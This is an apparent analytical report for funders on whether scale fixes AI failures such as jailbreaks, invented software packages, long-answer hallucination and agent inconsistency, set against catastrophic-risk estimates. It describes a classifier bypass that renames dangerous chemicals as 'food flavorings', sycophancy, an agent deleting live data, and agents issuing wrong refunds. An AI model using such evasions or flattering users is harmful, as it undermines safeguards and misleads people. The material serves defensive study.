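The jailbreak correlations were also negative, so the more capable models resisted jailbreaks slightly less. The relationship is weak, and only one of the three correlations is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which with 26 models requires a rank correlation of about 39%, positive or negative. But there is no evidence here that scale was improving jailbreak resistance. Resistance to an older kind of trick question did rise with ability, with a correlation of 81.5% on one test. People make much the same arguments about both failures even though the results differ, so each failure needs to be measured separately.

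A high correlation is also weak evidence of how fast a fault is shrinking. Three models with error rates of 40%, 39% and 38% could produce a correlation of 100% even though the problem barely changed. Ren and colleagues partly address this by reporting how steeply some scores rise.

### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers often install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, by name from public registries. If a model invents a package name, a criminal can register that name and upload malicious code under it. Anyone who then follows the model's suggestion will install the malicious code.

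In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) used 270 programming requests to test whether 17 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, notice when a request makes no sense. Some requests asked for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the different items in a stream using the same amount of memory however many items there are. Others asked for code using a package with a believable name that nobody had published. The right response was to point out the problem. Another model graded the answers, and its grades agreed with human ones on 94% of a sample of 138.

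| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible but nonexistent items | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The percentages are hallucination rates. Larger models had much lower rates on impossible tasks and somewhat lower rates on plausible inventions, but they hardly improved on the packages in the last column. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, complied with all 22 of those requests.

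The difference makes sense. A model can work out that a theorem rules something out, but it can't work out by reasoning that nobody has published a package under a sensible name, so it has to know that already or look it up. Models did notice a misspelled package name 86% of the time, presumably because they knew the correct spelling.

The table still exaggerates the effect of size. All four small models came out in 2023 or 2024 and all five large ones in 2025 or 2026, so the large models are also about two years newer. Overall hallucination rates vary widely even among models of about the same size, from 29% to 68% for those with 31 or 32 billion parameters.

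The best comparison in the study is between two OpenAI models, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, which share a training recipe. Both hallucinated on 46% of the requests. The larger one hallucinated slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%) but did no better on plausible inventions (80% against 79%). The pair is an imperfect test of size because both models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. The larger model has more than five times as many parameters in total but uses only 1.4 times as many at once.

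Dasu and colleagues deliberately tried to make the models hallucinate, so their hallucination rates are much higher than a programmer would normally see. On 91 similar requests that did have a solution, models hallucinated 5% of the time.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, used ordinary programming questions instead. He put about 40,000 of them to each of five commercial and open models, the newest from March 2026, and checked every package they named against the live registries. Depending on the model, 3.63% to 5.02% of the packages did not exist. An earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues used the same questions and found a rate of 3.59% for the best model of 2024. Commercial models in that study averaged 5.2% and open-weight models 21.7%.

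The worst performers had caught up, but the best model of 2026 was no better than the best of 2024, and may even have been worse. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some correct code as errors, and his corrections together lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. If Spracklen and colleagues made some of the same mistakes, their best model's true rate was below 3.59%.

Size doesn't predict the results well here either. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lower rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model from the same company. Churilov has no explanation for this. Some features of the study may also have helped or hurt particular models. The questions had been public since January 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. Churilov ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, and it refused or failed to give usable code on nearly a third of the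 questions.

Both studies tested models that couldn't look up names. Churilov thinks that letting them search could eliminate these hallucinations, and Dasu and colleagues recommend checking names against a registry however large the model is. That would be a simple fix, and it wouldn't require a larger model.

### Long answers

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of size because it compares models within three open-weight families, with the largest models at 32 billion parameters. Chakrabarti had the models write long factual answers on various subjects, then used a version of Claude with web search to check whether each claim had support.

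He found that larger models start more accurately but deteriorate faster as an answer goes on. When Alibaba's Qwen3 models answered a set of general questions, the unsupported-claim rate of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, rose from 63% at the start of its answers to roughly 72%, a relative increase of 14%. The largest model's rate rose from 11% to roughly 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The large model's increase was also bigger in percentage points, at about 17 points against 9.

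The title overstates the problem. The large model was still far more accurate at the end of an answer than the small one was at the beginning, and overall 75.2% of its claims had support, compared with 37.1% of the small model's. The large model is clearly the better choice, but a user who checks the first few claims and finds them correct may trust the rest too much.

One false statement makes another more likely. In the Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the chance of an unsupported claim straight after a supported one fell from 74% to 29% as size increased. After an unsupported claim, the chance of another was higher, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model, where it was about 50%.

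Larger models also did not always do better. Chakrabarti tested the models on people and things that came up in real conversations with chatbots. The share of supported claims rose from 16.5% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 42.3% at 14 billion parameters, then fell to 37.1% at 32 billion. He ran the models without the extended reasoning that many products now use, and no human checked a sample of the verdicts. His results are a weak basis for predicting how commercial systems many times larger would perform.

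None of these three studies covers the large commercial models released since the spring of 2026. Those models may invent facts less often than these results suggest, so someone who expects hallucination to fade could reasonably want them tested before changing their mind.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

An average success rate isn't enough to tell whether an agent that did a job correctly on Monday will do it correctly on Tuesday. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 problems that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds, and they used only the 26 of its airline tasks that other researchers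 had found to be free of errors. They ran every task in both sets five times.

The outcome consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. The overall score is the average across all tasks. If an agent attempts a task five times, it scores 1 for succeeding every time, 0.36 for succeeding four times, and 0.04 for succeeding three times.

Two agents can both have an average success rate of 80% but differ in consistency. One always completes the same four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth. Its consistency is 1, and its owner can give the fifth task to a person. The other succeeds in four runs out of five on every task, so its consistency is 0.36 and its owner has to check everything.

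Consistency was low in all 15 models and improved little over two years of releases. Small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more from one run to the next.

The formula may partly explain this. An agent that fails a task every time also gets a perfect score of 1, since (2 × 0 − 1)² is 1. If a better model manages the same task in three runs out of five, its consistency drops to 0.04, though most users would prefer the better model. Some models may therefore look less consistent because they have started to succeed at hard tasks. The inconsistency can still cause harm, because someone who has seen an agent issue a refund correctly three times may stop watching it.

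Other parts of reliability did improve. Newer models were better calibrated, so when they reported 80% confidence that they had completed a task, they were right closer to 80% of the time. They also broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to check a customer's identity. The most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

An agent can be well calibrated without helping its owner decide which jobs to check. If it reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for its successes and its failures. Models' ability to tell the two apart improved on the airline tasks. On GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models. For many models, rewording a request could still change whether they succeeded.

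Calibration, rule-following and tolerance of faults generally improved with both model size and release date. These results fit the forecast better than the results for consistency do. But given the progress on calibration and rule-following, Rabanser and colleagues think developers probably trained for them deliberately. That would also fit the older finding that calibration error had little to do with accuracy.

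The researchers list several limitations. Their two sets of tasks cover only a small part of what agents do, and they tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each set. A language model judged the rule violations and could have made mistakes. The choice of measures and how to combine them was partly subjective. The researchers also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' answers where they could, so an agent running on more accurate but more random settings might be less reliable than the results suggest. Coefficient Giving expects incompetent failures to fade, but it still helped pay for this attempt to measure them.

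### The effort needed for a jailbreak

The most striking improvement is in resistance to jailbreaks, which is also the clearest example of progress that didn't come from scale. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that examines leading models. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But for requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts the increase at from minutes to several hours.

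In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the institute, attributes the improvement between those two models to "effort and investment, not model capability". Companies had trained their models to resist attacks and added separate classifiers, programs that monitor a conversation and try to flag harmful exchanges. The improvement therefore isn't strong support for waiting, though it would look that way on a chart.

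*State of Jailbreaks* reports that breaking a single model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. If the protection came from the model's general ability, it is hard to see why it would be so much stronger for biology. More likely, the developer worked hardest on that subject.

Differences between companies support the same conclusion. In July 2026 the safety research organisation FAR.AI ran the same tests on four leading models, looking for jailbreaks that would get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300. All four companies had the resources to train very large models, so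 those resources were evidently not enough to prevent jailbreaks.

More capable models can make the remaining jailbreaks more dangerous, because jailbroken frontier models keep most of their ability. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of 7.7% of its performance, compared with 33.1% for the weaker Haiku 4.5.

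The safeguards also complicate the argument for waiting. A company that has paid for protections against biological misuse may spend less on preventing its chatbot from helping someone harass a former partner. A funder who assumes from the 40-fold improvement that all jailbreaks will disappear could easily miss the ones that nobody is working on.

### Which failures fit the forecast

Scale seems to help most with faults that come from missing knowledge or weak reasoning. Larger models are better at rejecting common myths and recognising impossible tasks, and they get more facts right at the start of a long answer. Results within the Qwen3 family suggest that size accounts for some of the improvement, but they don't show that these errors will disappear.

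Jailbreaks don't fit this pattern, because resistance to them did not rise with ability in the older models and the later gains came from work on safeguards. The consistency of agents doesn't fit well either, though the evidence is narrower and the measure has the quirk described above.

For other failures, it is too early to tell. Calibration and rule-following in agents are improving, but nobody has separated the effect of size from the effect of training. Among 2024 models, the more capable ones were more sycophantic, though a change in training could reverse that. Weaker models have come to invent software packages less often, but the best models have not improved in this respect, though the newest flagship models might differ.

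Invented court citations are probably the same kind of failure as invented packages. A made-up case can have a believable name, a real court and a page number in the right range, and legal reasoning can't show that it doesn't exist. If the comparison holds, scale alone may do little to reduce this failure, which has the best-documented victims, but a tool that looks up every citation before the lawyer sees it might help a great deal.

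## How much harm can research prevent before better models arrive?

The value of paying for a fix such as a citation checker depends on how much harm there is to prevent, and on how much sooner the fix arrives because of the grant:

*harm prevented = yearly harm × share removed by the fix × years by which the funder brings the fix forward*

Yearly harm has three parts of its own:

*yearly harm = exposure × failure rate × harm per failure*

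Suppose, using invented figures, that people have 100 million risky consultations a year with chatbots, such as asking how to change the dose of a drug. If the chatbots make a serious error in 1% of them, and 1% of those 1 million errors injure someone, there would be 10,000 injuries a year.

Researchers then develop a fix that prevents 30% of the 10,000 injuries a year. Developers start using it in month 6, and a better model makes it unnecessary in month 24. Over that year and a half, the fix prevents 10,000 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 4,500 injuries.

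The funder can't always take credit for all 4,500. If the developers would have shipped the same fix on their own in month 12, the grant brought it forward by half a year, and the funder can take credit for only 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1,500.

### More users can cancel out a lower error rate

The amount of harm depends on how much people use the models as well as how often the models fail, and people who expect better models to solve the problem are usually thinking of the failure rate. If the number of consultations doubles to 200 million a year while the rate of serious errors halves to 0.5%, there are still 1 million serious errors and 10,000 injuries a year.

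OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For every 100 million users, that is 150,000 and 70,000 people a week. If those shares hold steady, both groups will grow as fast as the user base.

A fix that removes 65% of bad responses leaves 35% of them, so the total returns to its old level once exposure has grown by a factor of about 2.9 (1 ÷ 0.35). The fix is still helping at that point, because without it the total would be about 2.9 times as high. Growth in exposure makes a fix more valuable, as long as the fix keeps working.

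### Old models stay in use after better ones arrive

In the invented example, everyone moves to the better model in month 24, but in practice some people and businesses stay on old models much longer. The table uses retirement dates from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, plus Microsoft's separate schedule for US government customers. Dates from December 2026 onwards are planned.

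| Model | Available through | Date of version | Retirement | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Anthropic | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | Microsoft, for US government | April 2025 | October 2027 | 30 |
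| GPT-4o, customised by the client | Microsoft | August 2024 | October 2027 | 38 |

These dates apply to businesses that build a model into their own software. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but businesses can keep using it for another eleven months. Some may use it for longer, because OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they offer.

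Business software doesn't necessarily switch to newer models automatically. In *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, the automation company Make warned customers that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they picked a replacement. A customer service bot built two years ago and not updated since may still be running a two-year-old model.

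An old model that is still available does little harm if few people use it. In May 2026, OpenAI retired o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT as part of removing older models with limited usage, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

A new flagship model also doesn't reach everyone immediately. Companies often give free users a smaller model because it costs less to run. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) calls this quick, conversational model "ChatGPT's most-used model". Businesses leaving GPT-4o may not move to the strongest model either. OpenAI recommends that they switch to GPT-6 Luna, which it also recommends as a replacement for GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model.

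Open-weight models can be used indefinitely, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. They are also especially hard to protect against misuse, according to AI Security Institute findings described in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. One possible protection is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute found that this worked for open-weight models of proteins, but that users might be able to undo the protection with further training.

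The longer people use a faulty model, the more harm the fault causes, but a fix prevents that harm only if it reaches the old models. Suppose half the consultations in the example stay on the old model for a year after month 24. A fix that works on the old model prevents another 5,000 × 0.3 = 1,500 injuries, while one trained only into a newer model prevents none of them. Fixes outside the model, such as a filter or a lookup tool, are therefore more useful for people who don't upgrade. OpenAI has used such a fix in ChatGPT to redirect sensitive conversations to safer models.

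### OpenAI's update for users in distress

OpenAI's October 2025 update is a good example of targeted work that changed a product already in use. The company wrote guides defining good and bad responses in sensitive conversations, checked the definitions with outside experts, trained its model to follow the guides and measured the results. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners helped, for example by writing ideal responses and rating the model's responses.

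OpenAI compared the version of GPT-5 it deployed on 3 October with the version of 15 August. It estimated that in real conversations, responses that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common where users showed signs of serious mental illness, and about 80% less common where they seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot. It also reported that such responses became 65% less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm, but attributed that fall to the new model and other safeguards together.

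Seven weeks is too short for growth in scale to explain much of this. The test scores also suggest that the targeted training mattered. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 93% on a mental health test and from 51% to 98% on an emotional reliance test. Scores changed by less than 10 percentage points in ten of the other eleven categories. However, OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so almost any change to the model might have produced some of the rise.

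The clinicians found a smaller improvement. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the newer model than from GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the 65% figure, because the clinicians' comparison used an older model and difficult conversations. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable.

All these results come from OpenAI, and they count responses rather than injuries. When bad responses fall by 65%, injuries could fall by much less if the remaining bad responses are the most dangerous, or by more if the update worked best in the worst conversations. So a funder can't use 65% in the formula as the share of harm removed.

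After the update, GPT-5's hallucination rate on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, rose slightly from 49% to 52%.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a second update, which dealt with danger signs that build up gradually. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes about serious warning signs so it can interpret a later request in light of an earlier conversation. In internal tests of long conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

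OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't judge the size of the effect. A 50% improvement could be a rise in safe responses from 40% to 60%, which removes a third of the unsafe ones, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three-quarters of them.

### Making a jailbreak defence cheap enough to use

Anthropic's work on classifiers shows how long it can take to make a promising result practical. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described a system that checks both users' requests and the model's answers. The researchers trained it on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow, such as help with chemistry homework, and what to block, such as help making chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks in tests from 86% to 4.4%.

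The original Constitutional Classifiers system, however, increased computing costs by 23.7% and, in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these drawbacks had made the system less practical to deploy. They also found ways around it, such as having the model refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", which looked innocent to a classifier that read only the answer.

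Cunningham and colleagues made the new classifier read each answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities but made the classifier cost 50% more to run. To save money, they had a cheap classifier screen every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. They later replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces as it writes. The final system adds about 1% to computing costs. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged only 0.05% of conversations.

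The new system also seems harder to break. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the earlier type of system. But the difference could be due to chance. If the new system were no better than the old, testers would find about four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. That calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they weren't. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, although experts had found some for an intermediate version.

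Anthropic ran these tests itself. The AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator, measured similar progress when it found that experts needed 40 times as many hours to find biological jailbreaks. But nobody has shown that either result led to fewer injuries. The classifiers also targeted weapons-related requests, so the tests don't show how much a similar system would reduce everyday harm.

The fall in wrongful refusals matters as much as the fall in cost. Suppose the chatbots in the invented example wrongly refused 0.38% of the 100 million consultations, leaving 380,000 people a year without an answer. If 1% of them came to harm as a result, that would add 3,800 injuries a year, more than the 3,000 that the fix prevents. A refusal rate of 0.05% would add 500 injuries.

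### Searching for facts, or declining to answer

Two obvious ways to reduce hallucination without a larger model are retrieval, in which the model searches for relevant documents before it answers, and abstention, in which it declines to answer when it is unsure.

*OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search*, an article in The Decoder, reports OpenAI's claim that the model, released in March 2026, hallucinated up to 26.8% less when searching the web and 19.7% less when relying on its own knowledge. If the fix in the example removed 26.8% of injuries, it would prevent about 4,000 instead of 4,500. But the figure is OpenAI's own upper estimate, and it measures hallucinations, not injuries. It also compares a new model with an old one, whereas measuring the benefit of searching would require testing the same model with and without search.

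Retrieval doesn't eliminate the problem. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested did retrieve documents, and they still hallucinated.

Models could hallucinate much less by declining to answer more questions. On SimpleQA, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 got 46% of the questions right and 49% wrong, which suggests that it declined only about 5%. If it had declined half of the questions it got wrong, its hallucination rate would have fallen to about 25% without any new knowledge. But it is hard to identify which questions a model should decline, and a more cautious model will also withhold some correct answers.

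Fewer hallucinations don't guarantee better advice, either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessor at asking for missing information and expressing uncertainty about health questions, but scored 10.1% lower on handling possible emergencies. Together, these changes could increase or reduce injuries.

### How a good fix can come to nothing

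Small changes to the example change the result a lot. In each row below, the fix still prevents 30% of the injuries when it first comes into use, and nobody else would have produced it.

| What happens | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|
| Developers use the fix from month 6 to month 24 | 4,500 |
| The fix is not ready until month 18 | 1,500 |
| The fix is not ready until month 24 | 0 |
| Developers with a fifth of the consultations adopt it in month 6 | 900 |
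| A new training run in month 12 halves its effect | 3,000 |

A funder therefore needs to ask how long the research will take, including the time to make a prototype cheap enough to use. The second classifier paper came a year after the first, even at a company that could test the system on its own customers. University researchers would also have to persuade a developer to adopt their work. Developers could be reluctant to adopt a fix that adds nearly a quarter to their computing bill, even if it works perfectly.

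A new training run can also undo part of a fix. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant 40 days after its October update. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the new model did slightly worse than the October version on the tests for mental health and emotional reliance, but still better than the August version. Early measurements on real users suggested that it did slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence.

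In March 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 89.5% for avoiding unacceptable responses about self-harm, down from 92.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI saw no corresponding rise in bad responses in trials with users. So the October work seems to have mostly lasted, but each new release needs checking, and only OpenAI can check it on real conversations.

A clearer reversal happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. The chatbot became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update. The company concluded that its changes had together weakened the main training signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

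A research result is more likely to last if the developer adopts both the fix and the test for the problem. OpenAI now includes emotional reliance and mental health emergencies in its standard safety tests, which is how it noticed the later declines. A grant that produced only a better-trained model would have no further effect once the developer replaced that model.

### Warnings, withdrawal and human review

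Research is only one way to reduce these harms, and some of the others could start immediately. The cheapest is a warning, but users get used to warnings and find them annoying. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, it advertised fewer unnecessary caveats as an improvement. OpenAI has also expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, but it hasn't published separate results for these measures, so their effect is hard to judge.

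Developers can often limit the damage an agent does without making the model more reliable. Separating test databases from live ones, as Replit decided to do, protects customers even if the agent keeps deleting things it shouldn't.

Withdrawing a product can work faster than research when a safer one already exists. Suppose half of the 10,000 injuries come from an old model, and its replacement would cause half as many. Withdrawing the old model today would prevent 2,500 injuries a year, or 5,000 over two years, which is more than the research in the example would prevent. This remedy might have helped Bowen Wan. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering update in April 2025 shows that a company can act quickly when users complain.

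But users may also complain when a company withdraws an old model. VentureBeat describes a passionate movement to preserve GPT-4o, which one critic took as evidence that the model was too good at catering to people's preferences. People who benefited from the old model would lose something too. A foundation can't withdraw a company's product, but it could pay for independent tests to show which old models are dangerous, or for campaigns to remove them.

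Having doctors review every consultation would be slow and expensive. Five minutes of a doctor's time for each of the 100 million consultations, at $120 an hour, would cost $1 billion a year. If a classifier could pick out the riskiest 1%, the cost would fall to $10 million. If those consultations accounted for 30% of the injuries and the doctors prevented all of them, review would prevent 3,000 injuries a year, as many as the fix. If review started immediately, it would prevent 6,000 by month 24, but that would be possible only if somebody had already done the research needed to build the classifier.

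## How do these harms compare with catastrophic risk?

In the invented example, the fix prevented at most 4,500 injuries. If one in ten of them would have been fatal, the fix saved 450 lives. About 8 billion people are alive, so a project that spends the same money on preventing human extinction saves more lives on average if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 18 million (450 divided by 8 billion). If the funder can take credit for preventing only 1,500 injuries, the fix saved 150 lives and the threshold drops to about 1 in 53 million.

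This comparison uses expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 18 million chance of saving 8 billion people has about the same expected value as saving 450 people for certain.

The comparison leaves out the 4,050 people whose injuries would not have been fatal. If a funder counts ten such injuries as equal to one death, the fix is worth 855 lives and the threshold roughly doubles, to about 1 in 9 million. That strengthens the case for the reliability project, but people disagree about the rival project's effect by far more than a factor of two.

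The threshold is harder to reach when extinction is less likely. If the chance of extinction is 5%, the rival has to remove about one part in 900,000 of the risk. If the chance is one in a million, it has to remove more than 5% of the risk, which is a lot for a single grant.

### Counting only people alive now

This comparison can trouble even a funder who doesn't care about the distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the American government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They use the kind of cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

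The estimate here defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Its probabilities come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these risks come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

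Shulman and Thornley then describe a ten-year programme that includes vaccine development, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of preventing one death is $7 million, so the benefit is about $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans who are already alive, and this $517 billion still exceeds the programme's cost.

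This doesn't show that a particular AI safety grant is a good buy, since the programme covers much more than AI.

### Adding future generations

Counting people who don't exist yet makes the stakes much larger. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) supposes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10^16 future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives on average. Bostrom treats this estimate as conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

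The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their value adds up, and that a life counts equally whenever it takes place and whether or not the person exists yet. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second ends human history. Someone who thinks nobody loses anything when a happy person is never born can reject Parfit's view and still count the 8 billion people alive today.

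Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, mostly grants Bostrom his moral assumptions and disputes the arithmetic. Humanity has to survive every later century too, so avoiding extinction in this one does not secure a billion years. If the risk is 20% a century, the chance of surviving one century is 0.8, two centuries 0.64, three centuries 0.512, and so on, and over all future centuries these chances add up to 4. With a billion lives a century, the expected future contains 4 billion lives, about half the number of people alive today. At a risk of 1% a century, the total is about 100 billion.

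Oddly, the more dangerous people think later centuries will be, the fewer future lives they can expect to save by preventing one catastrophe now. Thorstad adds that the population may shrink even without a disaster. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, because families keep having fewer than two children on average.

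The main reply is that the risk may not stay high. If humanity gets through a few dangerous centuries and the risk then falls permanently to almost nothing, most of the enormous future Bostrom describes can again be expected. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis and discusses it only briefly in the paper. A funder who relies on it is making a prediction about how safe people will be thousands of years from now.

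Thorstad's criticism barely weakens the argument based on people now alive, because extinction in 2040 would kill 8 billion people whatever later centuries would have been like. The table shows how much a rival project must reduce the chance of a catastrophe to match the fix, for different death tolls.

| Lives at stake | Threshold if the fix saves 450 lives | Threshold if it saves 150 |
|---|---|---|
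| 800 million (a tenth of people alive) | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 5.3 million |
| 5 billion (Shulman and Thornley's minimum) | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 33 million |
| 8 billion (everyone alive) | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 53 million |
| 12 billion (everyone alive and Thorstad's 4 billion) | 1 in 27 million | 1 in 80 million |
| 10^16 (Bostrom's conservative figure) | 1 in 22 trillion | 1 in 67 trillion |

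### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past frequencies, so researchers ask people for their estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Among the 1,321 who estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

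The research group AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the median had risen to 10% and the mean was 18%. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, so the rise may partly reflect who chose to answer. A quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

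Other groups have asked about different outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives a panel of AI experts' views from May and June 2026, including their estimates for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes an assessment by more than 270 experts for the MIT AI Risk Initiative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers the audience at a Harvard talk, who answered a version of the 2023 question before it began.

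| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 10% (median) |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment | about 50% (median) |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people killed by 2100, if AI progresses slowly | 2% (median) |
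| Forecasting panel, 2026 | Over 10% of people killed by 2100, if AI progresses rapidly | 10% (median) |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% (median) |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative experts | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

Several of these numbers look alike but mean different things. In the two surveys of AI researchers, "disempowerment" includes futures in which everyone survives but humanity permanently loses control of its affairs. That could be terrible, but a funder can't estimate expected deaths by multiplying its probability by 8 billion. The MIT experts' 10% covers a financial disaster in which nobody dies. The forecasting panel's 2% and 10% are both conditional on rapid progress, so a funder would also need to know how likely that is.

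Small changes in a question's phrasing also affect the estimates. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the 2023 survey's finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the phrasing, gave more than a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. When respondents instead had to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from very good to extremely bad, 38% gave at least 10% to the worst category. Shulman and Thornley themselves warn that AI researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers to nearly identical questions.

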